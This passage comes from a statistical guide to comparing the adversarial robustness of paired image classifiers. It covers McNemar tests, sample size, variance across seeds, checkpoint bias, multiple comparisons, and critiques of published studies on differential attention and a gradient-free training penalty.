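with $p = 1$ when $b = c$. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example small enough to check by hand. On 20 problems, one method solves 8 that the other gets wrong and fails on 1 that the other gets right. The exact p-value is $2 \times (1+9)/512$, or 0.039, and the 11 problems on which the methods agree play no part in it.

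The exact McNemar test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive at a nominal 5% level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. The chi-squared test's rate went above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never above 5.4%. A third version, mid-p, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate never exceeded 5%, and it was almost as good as the chi-squared test at detecting real differences. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation.

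With a thousand discordant images (those that only one of the networks classifies correctly), the versions of McNemar's test give nearly the same p-value, but their p-values can still fall on opposite sides of 5%. Kotawala gives an example in which two language models differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value is 0.049 with the chi-squared version and 0.054 with the exact version. A researcher should choose the version before seeing the result, and mid-p is a sensible default.

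### What a significant gap means

A significant result is evidence that the two networks differ in accuracy under this attack, on images of this kind. It doesn't rule out attack slack as the cause, because $b$ and $c$ depend on which adversarial examples the attack found. Under Auto-PGD, Ding's CIFAR-10 network led Mądry's by 5.4 points, which is more than seven standard errors even if we treat the two accuracies as independent, yet the order reversed under AutoAttack. The test also applies only to these two trained networks, so it can't show whether the gap would remain if we retrained them.

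### Why the net count is not enough

A lead of 14 images can be significant or not, depending on how many discordant images there are in total.

| Discordant images | $b$ and $c$ | $z$ | Chi-squared p | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 and 13 | 2.21 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 57 and 43 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The net lead is significant at the 5% level under the chi-squared test if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{b+c}$, or about twice the square root of the number of discordant images. Most papers print only the two accuracies, which give $b-c$ but not $b+c$. For example, Rice's CIFAR-10 network leads Qin's by 58 images out of 10,000 under AutoAttack. That lead is significant if no more than 875 images are discordant, but we can't tell from the published accuracies whether that is the case.

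Sometimes the two accuracies alone show whether a difference is significant. The number of discordant images can't exceed the two networks' survivors added together, or their failures added together. In the logit-pairing study, the CIFAR-10 networks with half adversarial training had 105 and 73 survivors out of 1,000 after the strongest attack. If both were tested on the same 1,000 images, at most 178 were discordant, so $z$ is at least $32/\sqrt{178}$, or 2.4, and the difference is significant however much the survivors overlap. With full adversarial training, the difference was three images. Even if those were the only discordant images, the exact p-value would be 0.25, so the difference isn't significant. For the MNIST pair that finished 23 images apart, the bounds don't show whether the difference is significant.

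Reporting $b$ and $c$ takes only two numbers, but publishing the outcome for every image is even better because readers can then run the same test on a subset, such as the images that both networks classify correctly before the attack.

### How many images are needed?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given true size. Suppose the true gap is $\delta$. The measured gap varies around $\delta$ with standard error $SE$, and it is significant when it exceeds $1.96\,SE$. For this to happen 80% of the time, $\delta$ must be another $0.84\,SE$ above the threshold:

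$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE.$$

Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are discordant, so that $SE = \sqrt{(\pi - \delta^2)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\pi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

| Discordant share | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12,600 | 3,100 | 780 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of images needed to detect it. With 10% discordant images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set is enough to detect a gap of 1 point, but a gap of half a point would take about three times as many images. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use a fixed subset of 5,000 images to save computing time. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power would be about 1.3 points on that subset and 2.8 points on 1,000 images.

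The discordant share has to come from a trial on separate images or from similar pairs of networks. Kotawala found that three widely used formulas and programs for unpaired comparisons give half the required number of images if the user multiplies their output by one minus the correlation to account for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result was 515 images instead of 1,028.

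These figures assume that the images are independent. If the test set contains groups of similar images, the required number grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC},$$

where $m$ is the average group size and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the scores of +1, 0 and −1 are within a group. With ten video frames from each scene and an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two language models were 6.6 points apart on questions from 14 subjects, with an average of 859 questions per subject. The ICC was only 0.036, but allowing for it raised the required number from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contained. For images, classes could be treated as groups in the same way if the claim is meant to extend to classes outside the test set. If it concerns only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, near-duplicate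 images are the greater worry.

### Randomness in the attack

The measured gap would also change a little if the researcher reran the attack on the same images, because PGD's starting points and Square Attack's moves are random. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on several published networks. The table shows the three they tested under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with the standard error from sampling test images added for comparison.

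| Network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from sampling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 0.48 points |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 0.45 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.61 points |

Sampling error is 25 to 60 times as large. Plain PGD varies slightly more than AutoAttack from run to run. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks three times each and report a spread of 0.02 to 0.04 for PGD and 0.00 to 0.02 for AutoAttack. They label these figures variances, but the figures seem to be standard deviations in percentage points, since they agree with the AutoAttack results above.

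If each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 points across seeds, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.06 points, or six images in 10,000. This matters only for very small leads. For example, the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues published in 2021 includes two networks with 57.14% accuracy and one with 57.09%, a difference of five images. A lead that small can't be significant under the exact test anyway, because the p-value is 0.06 even if those are the only five images on which the networks differ.

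Two attack runs on the same network can leave the same number of images correct but break different ones. In the earlier example, each run left 48 images correct, but only 45 were correct in both, so the network has six discordant images when compared with itself. Such images add to $b+c$ in a comparison of two networks and increase the standard error. The formula therefore already accounts for the attack's randomness, provided that each image gets its own random start. More restarts make the outcomes more repeatable.

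Software versions can cause differences of a similar size. Croce and colleagues saw one ImageNet network's clean accuracy change by up to 0.16 points, or eight images in 5,000, between versions of the same libraries. Both networks should run in the same software environment.

### Many budgets, attacks and datasets

A researcher who compares two networks at four perturbation budgets and two step counts on three datasets runs 24 tests. If the tests were independent and the networks equally robust, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. The real probability is lower because tests on the same images are closely related, but it is still well above 5%.

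The researcher can reduce the number of tests by combining runs with different step counts image by image, which leaves one table per budget and dataset. If the researcher has also fixed a main budget in advance, only three main tests remain, one for each dataset.

The simplest correction for those three tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0167. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and finds at least as many significant differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. If the three p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all three are under Holm's. Both methods remain valid when the tests are related. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*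 uses Holm's method within each dataset.

*Maya a1* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among listed options, tests ten gaps without correcting for multiple comparisons. Instead, it requires a p-value below 0.01 and a gap of at least 5 points, both set before the results of its fixes were computed. The stricter p-value threshold limits the chance of any false positive among the ten to about 10%, and the minimum gap lowers it further. But a 5-point minimum would exclude most of the gaps between paired networks that this section considers, so Holm's method suits them better.

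Adding images in stages creates the same problem, because each look at the p-value is another chance of a false positive. Attacks take a lot of compute, so a researcher may test 1,000 images and add more only if the result isn't significant yet. The researcher should either fix the number of images beforehand or use a test designed for repeated looks. One such test, which Kotawala applied to 12,032 questions, required 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end.

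### Confidence intervals and equivalence

A p-value shows how surprising the data would be if the true gap were zero. A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data, and for large samples its 95% version is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,SE.$$

For the 1-point gap on 10,000 images, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The first network is probably ahead, but its lead could be under half a point. For the same gap on 1,000 images, the interval runs from −1.0 to 3.0 points. The first network could be slightly behind, level or nearly 3 points ahead, so it would be wrong to report that the two networks are equally robust. Kotawala likewise warns that a gap too small for a benchmark to resolve is not evidence of equality.

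Before testing whether two networks are equivalent, the researcher must choose a margin, the largest accuracy gap to treat as negligible. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One must reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at or above the margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is at or below minus the margin. Both do so when the 90% confidence interval, $(b-c)/n \pm 1.645\,SE$, lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

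Suppose $b$ is 505 and $c$ is 495 on 10,000 images. The gap is 0.1 points, and its 90% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6. This is enough to show that the networks are equivalent within a margin of 1 point, but not within half a point. If the true gap is zero and 10% of images are discordant, a test needs about 8,600 images to have 80% power to show equivalence within 1 point, and about 34,000 within half a point. Showing that a new layer does not reduce robustness therefore takes at least as large a test set as showing an improvement equal to the margin.

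Two networks can differ by a statistically significant amount and still count as equivalent. For example, if the first network alone classifies 27 of 10,000 attacked images correctly, and the second alone classifies another 13 correctly, the first leads by 0.14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.04 to 0.24. That lead is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to matter to anyone who has set the equivalence margin at half a point.

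## Would the gap remain if both networks were trained again?

A gap of 1 point on 10,000 images can be highly statistically significant and still disappear when both networks are retrained, because new random initial weights and a new image order produce different networks. Using more test images doesn't prevent this.

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the two methods' average adversarial accuracies over all possible training runs, for a given test set and attack. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the amounts by which two particular runs differ from those averages. The measured gap is then

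$$R_1 - R_2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (u_1 - u_2).$$

A claim about methods concerns only $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across independent runs, then $u_1 - u_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With one run per method, a researcher can't separate $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ from $u_1 - u_2$.

### How much does retraining change adversarial accuracy?

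*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 five times on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which the most common class has ten times as many training images as the rarest. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with two forms of adversarial training, four times each. These networks add random noise to the image before classifying it. The last column below gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, assuming the accuracies are normally distributed.

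| Networks | Runs | Mean accuracy under PGD | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 5 | 22.31% | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Patil and colleagues, PGD training | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 | 0.35 to 2.3 |
| Patil and colleagues, cheaper "free" training | 4 | 39.2% | 0.74 | 0.42 to 2.8 |

About one time in 20, two independent runs of one method would differ by more than 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.15, or by more than 2.1 points if it is 0.74. Four or five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, as the intervals show, so other researchers cannot safely reuse the value from either study.

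Patil and colleagues also tested two other norms and all three combined, and found standard deviations between 0.29 and 0.83. They take this as a sign that their results are easy to replicate. This is true of their main claim, because adding the noise layer raised accuracy against the three norms combined by 14 to 20 points, but a gain of half a point would be indistinguishable from this variation.

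The noise layer itself probably explains little of the variation in accuracy between training runs. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points between runs, but only 0.10 points when one trained network was tested ten times with eight noise samples averaged per prediction.

Some of the variation between runs comes from testing on a limited number of images. If 4.4% of 10,000 images are discordant, sampling alone gives the difference between two equally accurate networks a standard deviation of 0.21 points. A spread of 0.15 points per run implies the same standard deviation, so retraining may have changed which images Cho and colleagues' network got right without changing its underlying accuracy. For sampling alone to produce a spread of 0.61 points on 10,000 images, about 75% of them would have to be discordant, which is implausible for two runs of one method. On 1,000 images,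 7% would be enough.

### Ten seeds and certified accuracy

Le and Cao found a far larger spread in certified robustness. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, then ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The standard deviation of the networks' clean accuracies was only 0.057 points.

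| Budget | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

At one budget, the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. The small number of images doesn't explain this, because networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On a second dataset, photographs of Mars labelled for frost, the standard deviations ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31.

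These figures don't imply that accuracy under attack varies as much, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Suppose two seeds both give a worst-case accuracy of 90% and an adversarial accuracy of 92%. If many more units in one network can switch sign within the ball, the verifier might prove 30% of the images robust for that network and 80% for the other. Ordinary training, which Le and Cao used, does nothing to keep the bounds tight. They did not measure accuracy under attack, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the spread is due to the verifier.

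The choice of budget also matters. Le and Cao deliberately tested budgets at which certified robustness falls from high to low, where the mean drops by about 30 points for each additional 0.001. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which loses 6 points for each 1/255, would lose about 1.5 points over the same 0.001. An equal shift in the budget that a network can withstand therefore changes Le and Cao's mean about 20 times as much as the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy.

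The stopping rule complicates the comparison with clean accuracy. Each MNIST network was trained only until its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which forces the clean accuracies close together. The rule may also have stopped runs with different seeds at different stages of training, which could have added to the spread in robustness.

Le and Cao then surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to raise certified robustness. The largest improvement in each was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. They conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing, but this goes further than their evidence, because networks trained to be easy to verify may vary much less between seeds than ordinarily trained ones. The experiment does show that measured robustness can vary between seeds even when clean accuracy is nearly constant.

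### Training several pairs

To compare methods, a researcher needs several training runs of each. A good design is to train $k$ pairs of networks, each with one network per method. The two networks in a pair share the order of training images, the augmentation, the random starts for the training attack, and the initial weights wherever their layers match. All of these change from one pair to the next. The researcher then compares the methods using the $k$ gaps, one from each pair.

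Giving both programs the same seed may not give them the same data order or the same initial weights in the layers they share. If one network has an extra layer that draws random numbers for its weights, every later draw changes, including those that set the data order. It is safer to use a separate random generator for each purpose and to copy the shared initial weights from one network to the other.

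If the paired accuracies have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of one gap is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance of the gap. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because training can amplify a small early difference until the two networks have little in common.

Suppose five pairs give gaps of 0.9, 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.8 points. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.66, so the standard error of the mean is $0.66/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.295. The paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

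$$t = \frac{0.6}{0.295} = 2.03.$$

With five pairs, $t$ must exceed 2.78 for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.11, and the 95% interval, $0.6 \pm 2.78 \times 0.295$, runs from −0.2 to 1.4 points. The method may well be better, but the interval includes zero, so five pairs are not enough to establish that it is.

Under McNemar's test, by contrast, the gaps of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 points would each be significant if each pair had 10,000 test images and 10% of them were discordant. Pooling all five pairs as if they were 50,000 separate images gives a $z$ of 4.2, but this is wrong because it counts every image five times and ignores the variation between runs.

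The number of pairs needed depends on the spread, so the next table gives approximate numbers for each of the three standard deviations measured above. These numbers are for 80% power at the 5% significance level and assume that pairing brings no benefit.

| Standard deviation per run | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.61 | 26 | 8 | 4 |
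| 0.74 | 37 | 11 | 5 |

Few researchers have the resources to adversarially train 26 pairs of networks. With the larger spreads, most projects therefore cannot detect a half-point difference between methods, and the accurate result to report is an interval that includes zero.

The t-test accounts for variation from retraining but not from the choice of test images, since all the pairs are tested on the same images. To account for both, a researcher can resample both the images and the pairs many times and see how much the mean gap varies.

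### Three paired seeds

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) used a paired design with three seeds. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each seed changed the split into training, validation and test records, the initial weights, the order of the data and the attack's random start. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on how far the average predictions for men and women could differ. The test attack was ten-step PGD on six numerical features, with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations.

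Their results for each seed allow a t-test. The table's first two rows show how much higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The other rows show how much the fairness limit lowered the attack's success rate, compared with adversarial training alone. All differences are in points.

| Comparison | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | t |
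|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, logistic regression | 7.48 | 7.54 | 8.28 | 7.77 | 30 |
| Adversarial training, small network | 11.28 | 11.73 | 11.34 | 11.45 | 81 |
| Fairness limit, logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| Fairness limit, small network | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.7 |

With three pairs, $t$ must exceed 4.30 for a difference to be statistically significant. The benefit of adversarial training is well above this threshold, so three seeds are enough to detect a large and consistent difference. The fairness limit's apparent effect on attack success is not significant for either model. For the small network, seed 2 alone would have shown an improvement of almost a point, and seed 0 alone would have shown a slight deterioration.

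For logistic regression, the fairness limit lowered the success rate with all three seeds, which might seem convincing. But if the two methods were equally good, each seed would favour either one with probability ½, and all three would agree a quarter of the time. The two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses, therefore gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25.$$

The sign test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, because five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 and six out of six give 0.031. The t-test can reach it with fewer pairs because it uses the size of the differences, but it assumes the differences are roughly normal, and three values are too few to check that.

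Rivas and Frank do not claim statistical significance. Their three training sets overlap because all come from the same 45,222 records, so the runs are not fully independent and the t-values are probably somewhat too high.

### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

More seeds don't help if the two networks differ every time in something other than the method, such as when training stops. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, describe robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues reported in 2020. Accuracy on attacked test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, then declines as adversarial training continues. Rice and colleagues recommended stopping early. Zhang, Backes and Zhang suggest that the decline occurs because the network becomes overconfident on the attacked training images.

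Cho and colleagues show how much the choice of checkpoint (a network's saved state at one point in training) can affect a comparison. They report results for each network at its last epoch and at its best epoch, judged by accuracy under 20-step PGD. The table gives the lead of standard adversarial training over TRADES, in points, on long-tailed versions of three datasets. Both networks in each comparison have the same architecture.

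| Dataset | Attack | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | +0.64 | −1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +0.56 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | −1.74 | −3.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | −0.62 | −2.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | +0.46 | −2.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AutoAttack | +0.98 | −1.16 |

On two of the three datasets, which network ranks higher depends on the checkpoint, even under a stronger attack. Standard adversarial training lost between 2.2 and 4.5 points of accuracy under PGD from its best epoch to its last, while TRADES lost at most 1.2. A new layer that merely delays overfitting could therefore appear to improve robustness if the researcher compares only the final epochs. Plotting both networks' adversarial accuracy throughout training would reveal this.

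Picking the best epoch by accuracy on the test images creates a bias. Suppose ten late checkpoints of one network are equally robust, but their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the ten will be about 0.3 points too high on average. If the standard deviation for the other network is 0.6 points, its best checkpoint will be about 0.9 points too high, so it gains about 0.6 points on the first network from selection alone.

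The remedy is to set aside some training images, choose both networks' checkpoints on those by the same rule, and use the test images once. Rivas and Frank chose their checkpoints by the loss on separate validation records. The same applies to choosing among seeds. An engineer may reasonably deploy the best of five runs, but that run shouldn't be compared with a single run of the other method. With a standard deviation of 0.61 points, the best of five is on average 0.7 points above the method's mean.

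### Weight decay, network size and tuning

Weight decay can affect a comparison through the attack as well as through training, as Lee and Chandrakasan's correction for near-zero losses showed. Patil and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for some forms of adversarial training and 0.0002 for others, in line with earlier papers. They kept the same value when they added the noise layer, so weight decay doesn't confound comparisons with and without it, but it could contribute to differences between the training methods.

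A new layer often adds parameters, and the larger network may be more robust just because of its size. When Cho and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters, the PGD accuracy of standard adversarial training rose by 2.1 points on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Another method, RoBal, lost 1.4 and 2.5 points on the same datasets, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for size. A better control is to also train a version of the network without the new layer, widened to have about as many parameters as the network with it.

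Tuning effort is harder to match. Cho and colleagues tried 25 combinations of values for two of their method's settings, and robust accuracy ranged from 16.0% to 21.8%. For the competing methods, they used settings from earlier papers, which may have been well tuned for their original purpose. Still, the 5.8-point range within one method is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

The paper did control for training time. Its method first trains a helper network, so three competing methods were trained for twice as many epochs. RoBal's accuracy under PGD barely changed, while the other two lost 0.9 and 1.7 points, so longer training doesn't explain the method's lead.

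Data augmentation mattered more. Without extra augmentation, the new method had 22.4% accuracy under PGD and a competitor, AT-BSL, had 18.0%. An automatic augmentation scheme raised AT-BSL to 22.8%, slightly above the new method without the scheme. When both methods used the scheme, the new method led by 1.8 points instead of 4.4. A researcher who had changed the method and the augmentation together would have credited the method with both effects.

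Giving both networks identical settings can be unfair, since a learning rate chosen for one may suit the other badly. It is fairer to give each network the same number of tuning trials over the same range of settings, judge the trials on validation images, and then fix the settings before training the pairs. Tuning a setting that only one network has, such as the amount of noise in Patil and colleagues' layer, gives that network extra chances to do well, so those trials should count towards its allotted number.

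## How do published comparisons of paired networks hold up?

In each of three recent comparisons, the results support the main conclusion at some budgets but not at others. None of the papers reports the number of discordant images.

### Differential and standard attention

An attention layer in a transformer computes weights that determine how much each part of an image draws on every other part. A table of these weights is called an attention map. Differential attention computes two maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and subtracts one from the other, so that distractions present in both cancel. The layer's output is

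$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V,$$

where $V$ holds the values to be combined and $\lambda$ is a learned number that normally starts at 0.8. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the subtraction also makes a network easier to attack.

Their reason for suspecting so is geometric. If the two maps have gradients of equal size at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the difference between the maps has a gradient

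$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\cos\theta}$$

times as large as that of $A_1$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, this factor is 0.2 if the gradients point the same way, 1.28 if they are at right angles and 1.8 if they are opposed. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposed gradients, and they often found them in trained networks. The formula alone can't show that differential attention is more fragile, because $A_1$ may have a smaller gradient than the single map of a standard layer.

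The experiments compared small vision transformers trained with standard attention (ViT) and with differential attention (DiffViT) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They also compared CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, with its differential version, DiffCLIP. The PGD attack used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps or the step size. Success rates were averaged over several runs, and the attack was then repeated with three random starts per image.

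In every CIFAR test of models with one attention layer, the attack succeeded more often on DiffViT than on ViT. DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and slightly more vulnerable on ImageNet. Using three random starts raised the success rates but did not change which network was more vulnerable. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that differential attention improves focus on clean images but increases vulnerability to attack.

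The exact figures published for ViT and DiffViT at several budgets come from networks with four attention layers on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the attack's success rate, so a higher figure means a more vulnerable network.

| Budget | DiffViT | ViT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.64% | 18.66% | +4.98 |
| 1/255 | 28.22% | 23.09% | +5.13 |
| 2/255 | 38.66% | 38.57% | +0.09 |
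| 4/255 | 63.18% | 64.90% | −1.72 |

DiffViT is clearly more vulnerable at the two smallest budgets, about equally vulnerable at 2/255 and slightly less vulnerable at 4/255. If the test used all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet validation images, the difference at 1/255 is about 8 standard errors and the reversed difference at 4/255 is about 2.5, even if we treat the two rates as independent. The test with three random starts did not include this pair, so we don't know whether the reversal would also appear there.

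The reversal also fits poorly with Takahashi and colleagues' explanation of deeper networks. On CIFAR, DiffViT became less vulnerable at 1/255 as they added layers, and eventually did better than ViT. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on most images for both. AutoAttack gave the same pattern as PGD. They argue that stacked differential layers cancel small perturbations but not large ones, so a deep DiffViT should compare best with ViT at small budgets. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the four-layer DiffViT compared worst at small budgets. They describe these results as the same trend, but only the narrowing of the difference at larger budgets fits that description.

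The success rates are hard to convert into adversarial accuracy because an attack counts as successful if it changes the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. For the one-layer DiffViT on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 87.0% and the success rate at 1/255 is 85.0%. Its adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 2.0%, if every changed label had been correct, to 15.0%, if the attack also changed the label of every image the network had wrong. For the Tiny ImageNet pair, the table of success rates doesn't include clean accuracies, so even this range is unknown.

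Another weakness of the CLIP comparison is that its attack lowers the similarity between the image and the correct class's caption, but the network predicts the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The attack can therefore lower every caption's similarity without changing the prediction. This may affect CLIP and DiffCLIP unequally, so some of the measured difference between them could come from the attack missing adversarial examples that exist, rather than from a difference in robustness.

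Takahashi and colleagues do not report repeating any training runs, and two of their other results suggest that repeated runs matter here. Starting $\lambda$ at 0.85 instead of 0.8 lowered the attack success rate on the one-layer DiffViT from 85.0% to 75.3%. Either the network is very sensitive to that setting, or two training runs can differ by several points for other reasons. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25/255 raised the same network's clean accuracy from 87.0% to 95.2%, although it more often lowers clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network was less vulnerable at 0.25/255 but more vulnerable at 1/255, where the attack success rate was 88.2%.

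The data support only the conclusion that the particular one-layer DiffViTs tested on CIFAR were more vulnerable than their standard counterparts. To show that differential attention itself has an effect, the most useful addition would be several trained pairs at each depth, compared by their retention on the images that both networks classify correctly.

### A training penalty that needs no input gradients

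Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every attack step requires a gradient with respect to the image. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replaced the attack with a penalty that requires no such gradient. (They still use gradients to update the network's weights.) At each ReLU layer, they take the difference between the layer's output and its input, $\text{ReLU}(h_\ell) - h_\ell$, and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a possible change in the logits. The penalty is

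$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} L\big(z(x) + \gamma\phi_\ell,\; c(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1. It is large when adding $\gamma\phi_\ell$ to the logits would move the network away from its own prediction $c(x)$. One pass through the training images took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps and about 13.4 seconds with three.

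Johnson and Rim compared these three methods and ordinary training on MNIST, using one small convolutional architecture. They attacked all four networks with the standard version of AutoAttack. In most tests, the budget limited the relative $\ell_2$ size of the change:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\lVert x \rVert_2.$$

They also ran some tests with the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. The table gives accuracies at a selection of their budgets.

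| Norm and budget | Ordinary | Penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.002 | 99.45% | 99.48% | 99.34% | 99.40% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
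| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.010 | 98.91% | 99.12% | 99.15% | 99.17% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.150 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

Johnson and Rim conclude that the penalty matches 40-step adversarial training up to a relative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.020, and falls behind at larger budgets. Over this range, the three defended networks differ by 1 to 14 test images.

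The largest lead in the paper, 35.19 points for 40-step training, is at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.150, so it isn't on the same robustness curve as those small differences. A typical MNIST image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 9.2, so a relative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.150 allows a change of length 1.4. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.150 lets each of the 784 pixel values move by 0.150, for a total length of up to 4.2. At a relative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.150, the lead is 15.70 points. The size of the budget matters as well as the norm, since the penalised and 40-step networks are only five images apart at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.010.

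At the smallest budgets, the defended networks agree mostly because of a ceiling effect. Even the ordinary network is within three images of both PGD-trained networks at a relative budget of 0.010. At 0.020, the penalised network classifies 34 more images correctly than the ordinary one. The number of discordant images is at most the sum of the two networks' errors, 240, so $z$ is at least $34/\sqrt{240}$, or 2.2, and the improvement is significant.

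The same bound supports the claim that the penalty matches PGD training, at least for these two trained networks. At 0.020, the penalised network classifies five fewer images correctly than the 40-step network, and the two make 201 errors in total. The 90% interval for the gap runs, at its widest, from −0.28 to 0.18 percentage points, so the networks are equivalent within a margin of 0.3 points.

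We can't tell from the accuracies where the 40-step network starts to pull ahead. The penalised network leads by only four images at a budget of 0.012 and trails by only one at 0.014. The smallest tested budget at which its deficit must be significant is 0.050, where it trails by 60 images and $z$ is at least 2.9. The two networks may thus be hard to tell apart over a wider range of budgets than Johnson and Rim suggest.

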